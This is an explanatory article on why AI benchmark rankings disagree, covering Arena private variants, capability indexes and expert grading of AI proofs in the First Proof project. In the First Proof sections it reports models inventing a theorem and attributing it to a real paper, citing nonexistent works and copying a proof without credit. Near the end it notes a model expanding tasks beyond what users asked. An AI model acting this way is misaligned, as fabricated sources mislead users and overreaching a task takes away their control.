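Before a release, companies can test variants of a model on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues objected that this lets a company publish its best result and keep the others secret. They counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They found that training on such data can considerably raise a model's scores on Arena-style prompts.

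The operators replied that every company could submit variants, and that a company that tested more often wasn't being unfair to the rest. They saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models, which the public couldn't try. They also rejected a simulation in the paper that treated a company's variants as equally good. They argued that if the variants differ, picking the best one gives users a better model.

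Both sides have a point, because picking the best of several variants selects for both quality and luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest-rated one will still be overrated by about 10 points on average, since the largest of 27 random errors is typically about two standard errors. New votes after the release remove the advantage from luck if the ranking stops using the old ones. Singh and colleagues' proposals, a published limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores, would address the problem more directly.

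The Llama 4 release also showed that a rating may belong to a variant that users can't get. The Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version came 32nd when the operators added it. They said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and announced a change to their policies. The main problem was that two different sets of weights had nearly the same name, rather than luck or the voting method.

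### Whether one number is enough

An overall ranking makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

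These are high correlations, and they support the idea of a general capability. If every pair among 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, one common factor would account for about 75% of the variation in ranks. But a correlation of this size still leaves room for disagreement about which model is best. For *n* models whose ranks on two tests differ by *d*, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

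Suppose five models take two tests, and the model that comes first on one comes third on the other, while the two models behind it each move up a place. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the Spearman rank correlation is 0.7.

The correlation is probably also lower among models of the same generation. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks cover many years of progress. Scores for one of them run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. People usually argue over the ranking of models released within a few months of each other. General progress has had little time to separate these models, so their particular strengths matter more.

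GPT-6 Astra led the ECI after its release with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering benchmarks it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates these figures by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and refitting only the capabilities, using scores from one field. It then rescales the results so that the two anchor models are again at 130 and 150. Astra's mathematics value of 170 means it does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Because of the rescaling, the values can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in programming. They are also less certain than the general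 index because each may be based on as few as two benchmarks.

Still, Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering is unlikely to be pure chance, because Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in most generations of Claude models. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general values.

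This pattern is a problem for the index's error estimates because the formula treats the gap between a model's actual and expected score on each benchmark as independent noise. But if Claude models do better than expected on one programming test, they will probably do better than expected on the next. Adding five more programming tests would then raise Fable 5.1's ECI and narrow its interval, even though the tests mostly measured the same strength again. The 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 therefore applies to capability as this collection of benchmarks measures it.

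A simple weighted average shows roughly how much the mix matters. Suppose software engineering had a quarter of the weight. To lead by two points overall while trailing by three in software engineering, Astra would need a lead of about 3.7 points on everything else. Fable 5.1 would then take first place if software engineering had more than 55% of the weight, which is reasonable for someone who uses a model mainly to write code.

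*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries a different approach and gives each model four abilities instead of one. Part of the reason is that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so a single difficulty scale can't describe both groups. In a model of this kind, the expected score depends on a weighted sum of the abilities, with different weights for each benchmark:

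expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The abilities are *θ₁* to *θ₄*, the weights are *a₁* to *a₄*, and *d* is the difficulty. A model that is ahead of another on all four abilities is better on any mix of tests, but if each is ahead on at least one, their order depends on the mix. The extra detail requires estimating four numbers for each model from the same limited set of scores.

Changes to an index can also reorder models within days. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in early September 2026. It improved the sampling in two tests and stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure in a third, among other changes. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, it had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53 and six points above Sol.

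ECI values also change over time, because Epoch AI fits all models together and each new score can shift the others. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 by November. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166 by late October, when Epoch AI reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with it. These shifts are at least as large as Astra's original two-point lead, so values from different dates aren't safe to compare.

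Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now rank above all the earlier ones on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November and is first on Artificial Analysis. The two indexes disagree further down. Artificial Analysis scores Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and the older GPT-6 Astra at about 57, but on the ECI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than not stronger than Opus 5.5. When two reasonable collections of tests put two models in opposite orders, the models are close enough that the choice of tests decides which one ranks higher.

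Neither kind of number measures how close a model is to doing a job well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

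## How experts grade hard work: the First Proof tests

Epoch AI could judge models on its own kind of work because its staff do that work every day. Far fewer people can judge a new proof in metric geometry. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, recruits experts who can judge such proofs to grade AI systems' solutions to unpublished research problems. It has released three main batches of problems in 2026.

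### Why these problems need human graders

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains ten problems that no script could grade. Four of them state a result and ask for a proof, so the question already contains the answer. One of the four is a variant of an old question about how short a paper Möbius band (a strip joined end to end after a half twist) can be for its width. The problem gives the limit, √3, and the solver has to prove it.

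Four more problems have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would get two right on average. Another asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, which roughly means a family of objects that they count. Many answers are correct. The three systems that passed each gave a different interpretation, and the problem's contributors had a fourth.

The last problem asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality holds. The contributors suspect that it holds up to *p* = 1/3, but their own solution proves it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Since nobody has the full answer, someone had to decide how much of an answer was enough.

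Formalising such proofs in Lean can take a huge amount of work, as with the 1.2-million-line Erdős proof. Letting AI models do the grading takes less work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tested a version of this on the same ten problems, with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh AI verifier then rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, which reduced the number of problems that seemed solved from seven to six. The 206 weren't a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten, and the second verifier may also have made mistakes.

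First Proof's informal first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Participants also ran their own systems, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked some of the company's entries as the best of a few attempts.

### The second batch: from problem to verdict

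For the second batch, First Proof ran every system itself. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, each with a solution of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They also wrote down in advance what was new about the argument, how it worked and how hard they thought the problem was. Another expert checked each human solution.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two effort levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. First Proof dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results. None of these models solved any of the final ten. The contributors couldn't try GPT-5.5 Pro because it wasn't available on terms that kept the problems out of OpenAI's records.

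GPT-5.5 Pro later solved five of the ten problems. This result doesn't cleanly measure how much better it is than GPT-5.5, because the screening kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had failed, which guaranteed GPT-5.5 a score of zero. GPT-5.5 Pro also took about 39 minutes per problem on average, longer than the trial had allowed.

First Proof accepted only systems that used publicly available models and whose code it could publish. Castelvecchi reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that this ruled out Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The results therefore reflect the models a mathematician could buy in June, which may have been much weaker than the companies' best.

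Four systems took part. One was GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, with a single prompt from OpenAI and the effort set to "xhigh". The other three were university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. First Proof gave each system the ten problems in one file and allowed it one run of up to 24 hours, with no token limit and no human help.

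Thirty specialists, three per problem, then met at Harvard for two days. They knew the systems only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three of them read each solution and chose one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** the referee has only stylistic objections.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the flaw takes significant work.
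- **Reject:** it isn't clear that anyone could salvage the strategy.

The first two verdicts count as a pass, so whether revisions are minor or major decides whether a system gets the point. The editors told undecided referees to call revisions minor if, once a mathematician who knows the field had fixed the error, they wouldn't need to see the correction. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, needed major revisions. One referee thought the approach was correct but that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything.

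Another rule barred graders from rating a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

The editorial board read the reports and gave each solution one verdict. The editors knew which system had produced which solution, so this last step wasn't blind. They also didn't simply count the recommendations. According to Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro and Momus received the same three recommendations on Problem 7, but the board rated GPT-5.5 Pro's solution essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's. Both verdicts are passes, so the difference didn't affect the score.

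### What the referees caught

Many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but the hard step only briefly. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8, for example, covers easy material at length, but its crucial step is a vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments and cites works irrelevant to the claim.

On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, then easily deduced the required result from it. The model attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

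The same model's solution to Problem 5 failed because of a subtler error. The problem asks whether a certain randomly driven equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The solution cites a published result as if it held everywhere, but it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions with a total probability of zero. Those exceptions are the main difficulty of the problem, and a non-specialist could easily have missed the error.

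Momus made cruder mistakes. Its solution to Problem 4 opened with two inequalities. A referee found that scaling all the lengths by a factor *c* multiplies the left sides by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can be true at every size. Momus also tried to prove the wrong answer to two of the yes-or-no problems, and its solution to Problem 10 depends on an invented definition.

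The referees also found copying. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the Möbius problem, had published a proof of the original conjecture, and three systems solved the new problem by adapting that proof. ProofCouncil's solution follows Schwartz's paper line by line in places, including the labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. Lean could have confirmed the argument but would not have revealed its source. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. The solution still passed because the mathematics was correct.

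The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted whether the systems would solve it. Problem 6, in lattice theory, had taken its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, yet GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both solved it essentially flawlessly. No system solved Problem 4, which had taken Guth about two weeks of part-time work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

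### Three systems built on one model

Three of the four systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the batch is also a natural experiment on what a harness adds. The table lists each solution's cost and the board's verdict on it.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor, $13 | Minor, $49 | Minor, $189 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor, $12 | Minor, $86 | Minor, $562 |
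| 3. Discrete probability | Reject, $16 | Minor, $712 | Reject, $637 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject, $10 | Reject, $951 | Reject, $208 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Reject, $11 | Flawless, $313 | Reject, $642 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Flawless, $11 | No solution | Flawless, $218 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless, $13 | Flawless, $44 | Minor, $480 |
| 8. Matroids | Reject, $14 | Reject, $321 | Major, $757 |
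| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor, $8 | Minor, $36 | Minor, $516 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major, $8 | Major, $673 | Reject, $589 |
| **Passes and total cost** | **5, $117** | **6, $3,186** | **5, $4,799** |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. If anything, GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better, with two flawless solutions to the harness's one, so the verdicts don't support Castelvecchi's ranking of the UCLA team second and OpenAI third.

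ProofCouncil passed two problems that GPT-5.5 Pro failed. Its solution to Problem 5 impressed the referees because it was correct and took a different approach from the human solution. Its answer to Problem 3 was partial but included a new family of cases, and all three referees recommended minor revisions.

ProofCouncil spent $215 in total on the four problems that the model alone also passed, and $1,945, or 61% of its bill, on the three it failed. Its most expensive solution, for Problem 4, cost $951 and was rejected. ProofCouncil made real progress on the problem and stated openly that it hadn't proved the main result, but none of the four verdicts covers a useful partial solution.

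ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's API produced a series of errors and the harness reached its time limit. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution was flawless, but it came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that it would have received the same verdict on this one. With a retry, ProofCouncil would probably have had a seventh pass.

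The evidence that the harness helped is weak, whether or not that seventh pass is counted. On the official verdicts, ProofCouncil alone passed two problems and GPT-5.5 Pro alone passed one, the most even split possible with three problems. Counting Problem 6 as a pass makes the split 2–0, which is as inconclusive as Astra's 2–0 on the Erdős conjectures.

Even a clear win for ProofCouncil wouldn't have shown that the harness made the difference. ProofCouncil also used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so a missing idea may have come from another model. It also cost 27 times as much as the bare model, GPT-5.5 Pro, and nobody ran GPT-5.5 Pro 27 times to see how many problems it would solve at least once. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in one system, so it isn't entirely bare.

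Momus passed only Problem 7, which all four systems solved. This result is of little use for judging Gemini 3.1 Pro because First Proof didn't run that model alone. The Princeton team also reported that a software fault had apparently corrupted at least four of its calls.

### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the results of the third batch on 14 October. The problems were again unpublished, but the human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Each system again had one run of up to 24 hours without human help. Thirty referees graded the anonymous solutions over two days at Carnegie Mellon University.

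The main change was that referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work). In June, "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a correct proof with missing citations, and the separate scores distinguish these cases. According to Jiang and colleagues, correctness scores run from −1 to 1, and a solution counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. A system that submits nothing gets zero.

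First Proof introduced the negative scores so that systems would rather give no answer than a wrong one. In the simplest case, a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. A system that has a probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if *q* is above 1/2, so a system should submit a proof only if the proof is more likely right than wrong.

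First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. The table shows which models each system used and how many of the ten problems it solved.

| System | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra at max effort | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
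| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil cost $1,888, so the two extra problems cost about $926 each. But ProofCouncil's one failure was a problem about geodesic boundaries that Astra alone solved, with a score of 0.67.

MerLean, a harness from another independent team, also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone. Bad luck or its second model may have lowered its score, but the result shows that a harness doesn't guarantee an improvement.

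Siege, Anthropic's own harness, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. The count of correct solutions treats the five missing answers as wrong, so it doesn't show the caution that negative scoring was meant to reward. First Proof didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 alone, and Siege ran it at high effort while Astra ran at max. The gap between three and seven therefore reflects differences in model, harness and effort.

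Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that the gap between open and closed systems is much wider in research mathematics than the four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. The result is evidence for this, but it comes from one harness and one open model, and Kimi K3 might have done better in another harness. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to learn how they fail.

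The new attribution scores show an improvement that the correctness scores would not have shown. First Proof reports that leading models cite earlier work much better than before, although only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil raised this to seven. Its writing was weaker, and a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

The announcement also states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That matches OpenAI's rise from five to seven, but it implies seven passes for ProofCouncil in June, and the published verdicts show six. First Proof doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the announcement's total includes Problem 6, the one lost to API errors. Scientific American also credited ProofCouncil with "six or seven", but because some solutions were close to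 the line between pass and fail.

Jiang and colleagues later ran their own harness, Ansatz, on both batches. They report ten passes out of ten on the second, including a partial answer to Problem 3, and nine on the third. These totals aren't comparable with ProofCouncil's six and nine because an AI verifier accepted the proofs, no referee graded them, and Ansatz got extra time on the hardest problems.

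### What ten problems and one run can show

Astra's score of seven out of ten has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, and long-run success rates from about 35% to 93% are reasonably compatible with it. Ten problems can establish only very large differences between systems.

For example, Astra solved seven problems that Humanize missed, and Humanize solved none that Astra missed. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only one time in 64. ProofCouncil's lead over Siege is also fairly secure. ProofCouncil solved all three problems that Siege solved, plus six more, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 32.

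ProofCouncil's lead over Astra alone is much less certain. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. Two equally good systems would split four problems at least this unevenly about 63% of the time. Adding the June results makes the split 5–2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 45% of the time. If Problem 6 counts as a pass, the split is 5–1 and the chance falls to 22%. ProofCouncil came out ahead in both batches, so its harness probably helps, but these results don't prove it.

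The comparison between batches is weaker still because the problems, the limit on the length of the human proofs and the definition of a correct solution all changed. The score for OpenAI's model rose from five to seven, a gain of 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 21. Other tests leave little doubt that GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than GPT-5.5 Pro, but First Proof's scores alone couldn't establish this.

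A failure in a single run is also weaker evidence than a success, because it may be due to bad luck or, as on Problem 6, a server error.

More problems and more runs would help, but referees' time is scarce. Williams told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is painful and thankless. The 39 solutions in the second batch needed 100 referee recommendations. The smaller of the earlier estimates for telling 50% from 55% was 310 problems. Grading two systems on that many problems would take about 1,600 recommendations at the same rate, or sixteen meetings like the one at Harvard.

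## Why experts rank the same systems differently

In First Proof's informal first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, OpenAI's system appeared to solve five and Google's Aletheia six. Experts disagreed about whether one of Aletheia's proofs was valid, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google therefore either led by one problem or tied with OpenAI, depending on whether that proof is accepted.

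Two experts may rank the same systems differently because they graded the same work differently, but often they have tried different problems, used different versions of a system or wanted different things from it.

### Where referees draw the line

Referees who find the same flaw may still grade it differently. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relies on a claim it presents as known, citing one paper that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but agreed that it wasn't in the literature and would take substantial work to prove. They spent a lot of time on it and came up with some ideas. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees still debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The rules allowed rejection only when a strategy wasn't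 clearly salvageable, so the verdict depended on how confident a referee was about a step nobody had yet proved.

GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10 was also close to this line. All three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed the solution between major revisions and rejection because it didn't prove the main technical result it needed. Another referee also wanted correct proofs of two key lemmas, but chose major revisions because the rest of the strategy was coherent.

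None of the disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were about whether a solution passed or failed, so they didn't affect any system's score. Small differences in judgement matter more when graders give partial credit. In 2025 xAI graded its own Grok 4 Heavy on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, and gave some solutions to the two hardest problems 5 or 6 points out of 7. One of those problems asks for a way to share whole cupcakes among several people. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok's solution works only if the cupcakes can be divided, and Epoch's reviewer would have given it a lower grade.

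### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. But two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if neither reads the proofs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreement, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

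In an invented example, two referees grade the same 50 proofs. Each passes 30 of them. They both pass 25 and both fail 15, so they agree on 40 and *p_o* is 0.80. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the proofs and both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so *p_e* is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28/0.48, or 0.58.

Now suppose the same referees grade 50 easier proofs. Each passes 45 and fails five, but they never fail the same proof, so they again agree on 40. Chance agreement is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ is −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

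Kappa also depends on the grading categories. The referees who debated ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 disagreed on First Proof's four-grade scale, but would have agreed if the only grades were pass and fail. Weighted kappa treats a split between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between "flawless" and "reject".

### Agreeing on every grade but not on the ranking

Even a κ of 1 doesn't guarantee the same ranking. In this invented example, two experts give two systems exactly the same marks out of ten:

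| | Correctness | Clarity | Credit to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| System B | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The first expert mainly wants correct proofs, and gives correctness 80% of the weight and clarity and credit 10% each. System A then wins by 8.1 to 7.2. The second expert has to turn the proofs into publishable papers, and gives correctness 40% and clarity and credit 30% each. System B then wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If clarity and credit have equal weight, System A wins only when correctness has more than about 64% of the total.

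First Proof's second batch shows how much such a choice can matter. Abouzaid and colleagues list every solution for which referees flagged missing or incorrect references. On the official count, ProofCouncil passed six problems, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Counting only passes with no flagged reference problems leaves ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness with two each, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Momus with one each. An expert who insisted on proper credit would therefore rank GPT-5.5 Pro level with Momus, which it beat by four problems on correctness.

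Clarity and elegance are also partly matters of taste. On Problem 7, some referees thought ProofCouncil's solution was closest to how a mathematician would write, and others said much the same of GPT-5.5 Pro's. The referees for Problem 9 found ProofCouncil's combinatorial interpretation simpler than the human one but more contrived, so a mathematician could reasonably prefer either.

Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 show the same conflict between criteria, here between solving hard problems and being easy to work with. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost per task, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a Chinese review whose writer found the early criticism somewhat unfair. But many early testers found Astra frustrating. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra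 and Sol*, reports complaints about unproductive loops, abandoned tasks and confusing summaries. One tester spent days on coding improvements that made a project perform worse. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

These reports are consistent with the scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. Some of the programmers' disappointment also matches a benchmark. On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, Astra only equalled its predecessor, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor.

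Experts sometimes use the same word, such as "alignment", for different criteria. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx test, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who quotes this result, calls Astra "pretty misaligned" because it often expands a task beyond what the user wanted. Both can be right, since a model may ask permission before it opens a patient's records and still misunderstand what the user wanted.

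### Different problems, and few of them

Experts usually test a system on problems from their own field, and a system's strength can vary greatly between fields. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded proofs in ten areas of university mathematics. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, but in graph theory Gemini passed 17 of the 19 problems and Claude passed 3. A graph theorist would therefore have ranked Gemini far above Claude, while a specialist in differential equations would have rated them equal.

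In 2025 Epoch AI hired two mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik, to try Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Ivanisvili gave it eight problems from his own research, and in six cases it cited works that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He concluded that users would have to check every reference by hand. GPT-5 Pro did much better on the same problems. Romik asked Deep Think to prove a lemma in number theory and to survey a famous open problem. Its references seemed accurate both times, and they included a recent paper he hadn't known about.

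These reports in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* could easily differ by chance. If six of the ten tasks were bound to produce bad citations and the tasks were assigned at random, Romik would have received two that produced good citations 13% of the time. The type of task may also have mattered, since a survey of a famous problem draws on better-known literature than an unsolved question from one person's research.

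Romik also tried a problem that he thought required creative leaps. OpenAI's older and smaller o3-mini had once solved it, to his amazement, but Deep Think failed. An expert who judged by that problem alone would have ranked o3-mini above Deep Think.

Small samples like these make experts disagree even when nothing else differs. Suppose a system solves half the problems that experts typically give it, and two experts try three problems each. Half the time, one will see it solve most of the problems and the other will see it fail on most.

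### Different systems under one name

Two experts may also be judging different systems. One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* advises readers to consider models, apps and harnesses separately, but informal verdicts often mention only a brand name. Google's Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Ivanisvili and Romik used a variation of that system that scored 61% on the same problems in Google's evaluation, enough for bronze.

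The two mathematicians who assessed Grok 4 for Epoch AI, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, used the standard model rather than Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel and produced xAI's most notable Olympiad result. The standard model's answers also varied with how it was accessed. Epoch AI asked it how many trucks are needed to carry 80 heavy flagstones, a question with a tempting wrong answer. It was right ten times out of ten through the API but wrong about half the time in the web app.

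A product can also change between its review and its release. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. Sottiaux has an interest in that explanation, but reviewers can check it by repeating their tests on the released version.

Experts' verdicts given far apart in time may differ only because the models improved. Terence Tao once compared earlier AI models to "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistants. In May 2026 another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, was far more impressed by GPT-5.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD level math research* presents the two verdicts together, but also notes that Tao's more recent comments were much more positive.

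### Skill, loyalty and money

An expert's verdict also depends on what they can get out of a system. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, used GPT-5 on a problem in quantum complexity theory. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson describes telling the model how he knew its answer was wrong, getting something better, and repeating this a few times. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) writes that he would have called the final idea clever if a student had proposed it. Someone who couldn't spot the first error, or who stopped there, would have formed a much lower opinion of the same model. First Proof allows no human help, so it measures something different from what Aaronson experienced.

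The wording of the initial prompt can also affect a model's score. When the testing group MathArena ran Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, many of the model's answers had no justification. xAI suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, which produced longer answers. Grok 4 scored 12% in the first run and 21% in the second.

Reviewers usually know which system they are using, and many have a favourite. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) starts by saying he prefers Claude, then ranks GPT-6 Astra a level above it. A verdict that goes against the reviewer's stated preference is more convincing than one that agrees with it, but this one is still based on one person's work. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) also prefers Astra for everyday work but still uses Claude for design. An AI company that sells a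 tool for analysing customer conversations sponsored that review. The sponsorship gives Shumer no clear reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it means the review earns money from attention.

Google and xAI paid for Epoch AI's two reports, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Both reports include findings unfavorable to their sponsors. The Deep Think report documents the false citations, and the Grok report calls some of xAI's performance charts misleading. Payment may still influence which systems and questions get studied in detail.

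First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses such donations partly to pay referees. The referees graded blind, so they couldn't easily favour a donor. The editors weren't blinded, but the donations don't pay them. First Proof also barred problem contributors from doing any work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

### Blind refereeing and informal verdicts

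The two kinds of judgement can be compared directly for GPT-5.5 Pro. Gowers (2026) reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. He judged the result equal to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", a remark quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). About a month later, First Proof's referees passed five of the same model's ten solutions and found an invented theorem in another.

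These verdicts are compatible. A model that solves half of a set of research problems will produce some excellent results, and an expert who gets one of them has good reason to be impressed. Gowers's account shows what GPT-5.5 Pro can do, but First Proof is more useful for ranking systems because it gives a rough idea of how often the model succeeds.

One strength of informal judgement is that experts notice things nobody thought to test. Panova and Naskręcki both found Grok 4 exceptionally good at searching the mathematical literature. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath didn't support web search at the time, so Grok's score couldn't have reflected this ability. FrontierMath also checks only final answers, so Deep Think's false citations wouldn't have affected its score. Informal judgement is also quick. Within a day of GPT-6.2's release, testers reported that it abandoned tasks, whereas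 First Proof's second batch took from March to June.

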